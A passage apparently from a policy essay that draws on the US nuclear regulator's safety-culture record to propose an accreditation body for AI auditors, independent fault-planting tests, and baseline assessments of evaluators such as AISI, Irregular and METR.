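Outsiders have still struggled to learn what managers did about the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* reports that a campaigner asked in March 2013 for records of the agency's response to the 2009 survey and waited nearly a year for the first documents. An internal watchdog's strength also depends on its budget, and the White House's proposal for 2027 would cut the inspector general's funds by 24.2%, three times the cut for the agency as a whole.

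Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms. They also recommend periodic in-depth assessments of an AI company's safety culture, with extra reviews after serious incidents. The auditor of auditors could assess evaluators' culture on the same schedule.

Until such a body exists, an evaluator could run its own survey and quarterly counts and publish the results. An outsider with no stake in the evaluator's contracts should choose the sample of tests, search for unreported near misses and plant the faults. AI developers should not do this, because they could benefit from a lenient evaluator. Another evaluator could do it if a third party selected that evaluator, so that two friendly organisations did not end up assessing each other.

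A first round in early 2027 would be too late to give a baseline for AISI, Irregular and METR from before the 2026 reforms. It could still record their practice while the incidents were recent, giving an assessor in 2029 something to compare with. To find out whether the reforms improved anything, the assessor would also need the test records from before July 2026, which each of the three would have to keep.
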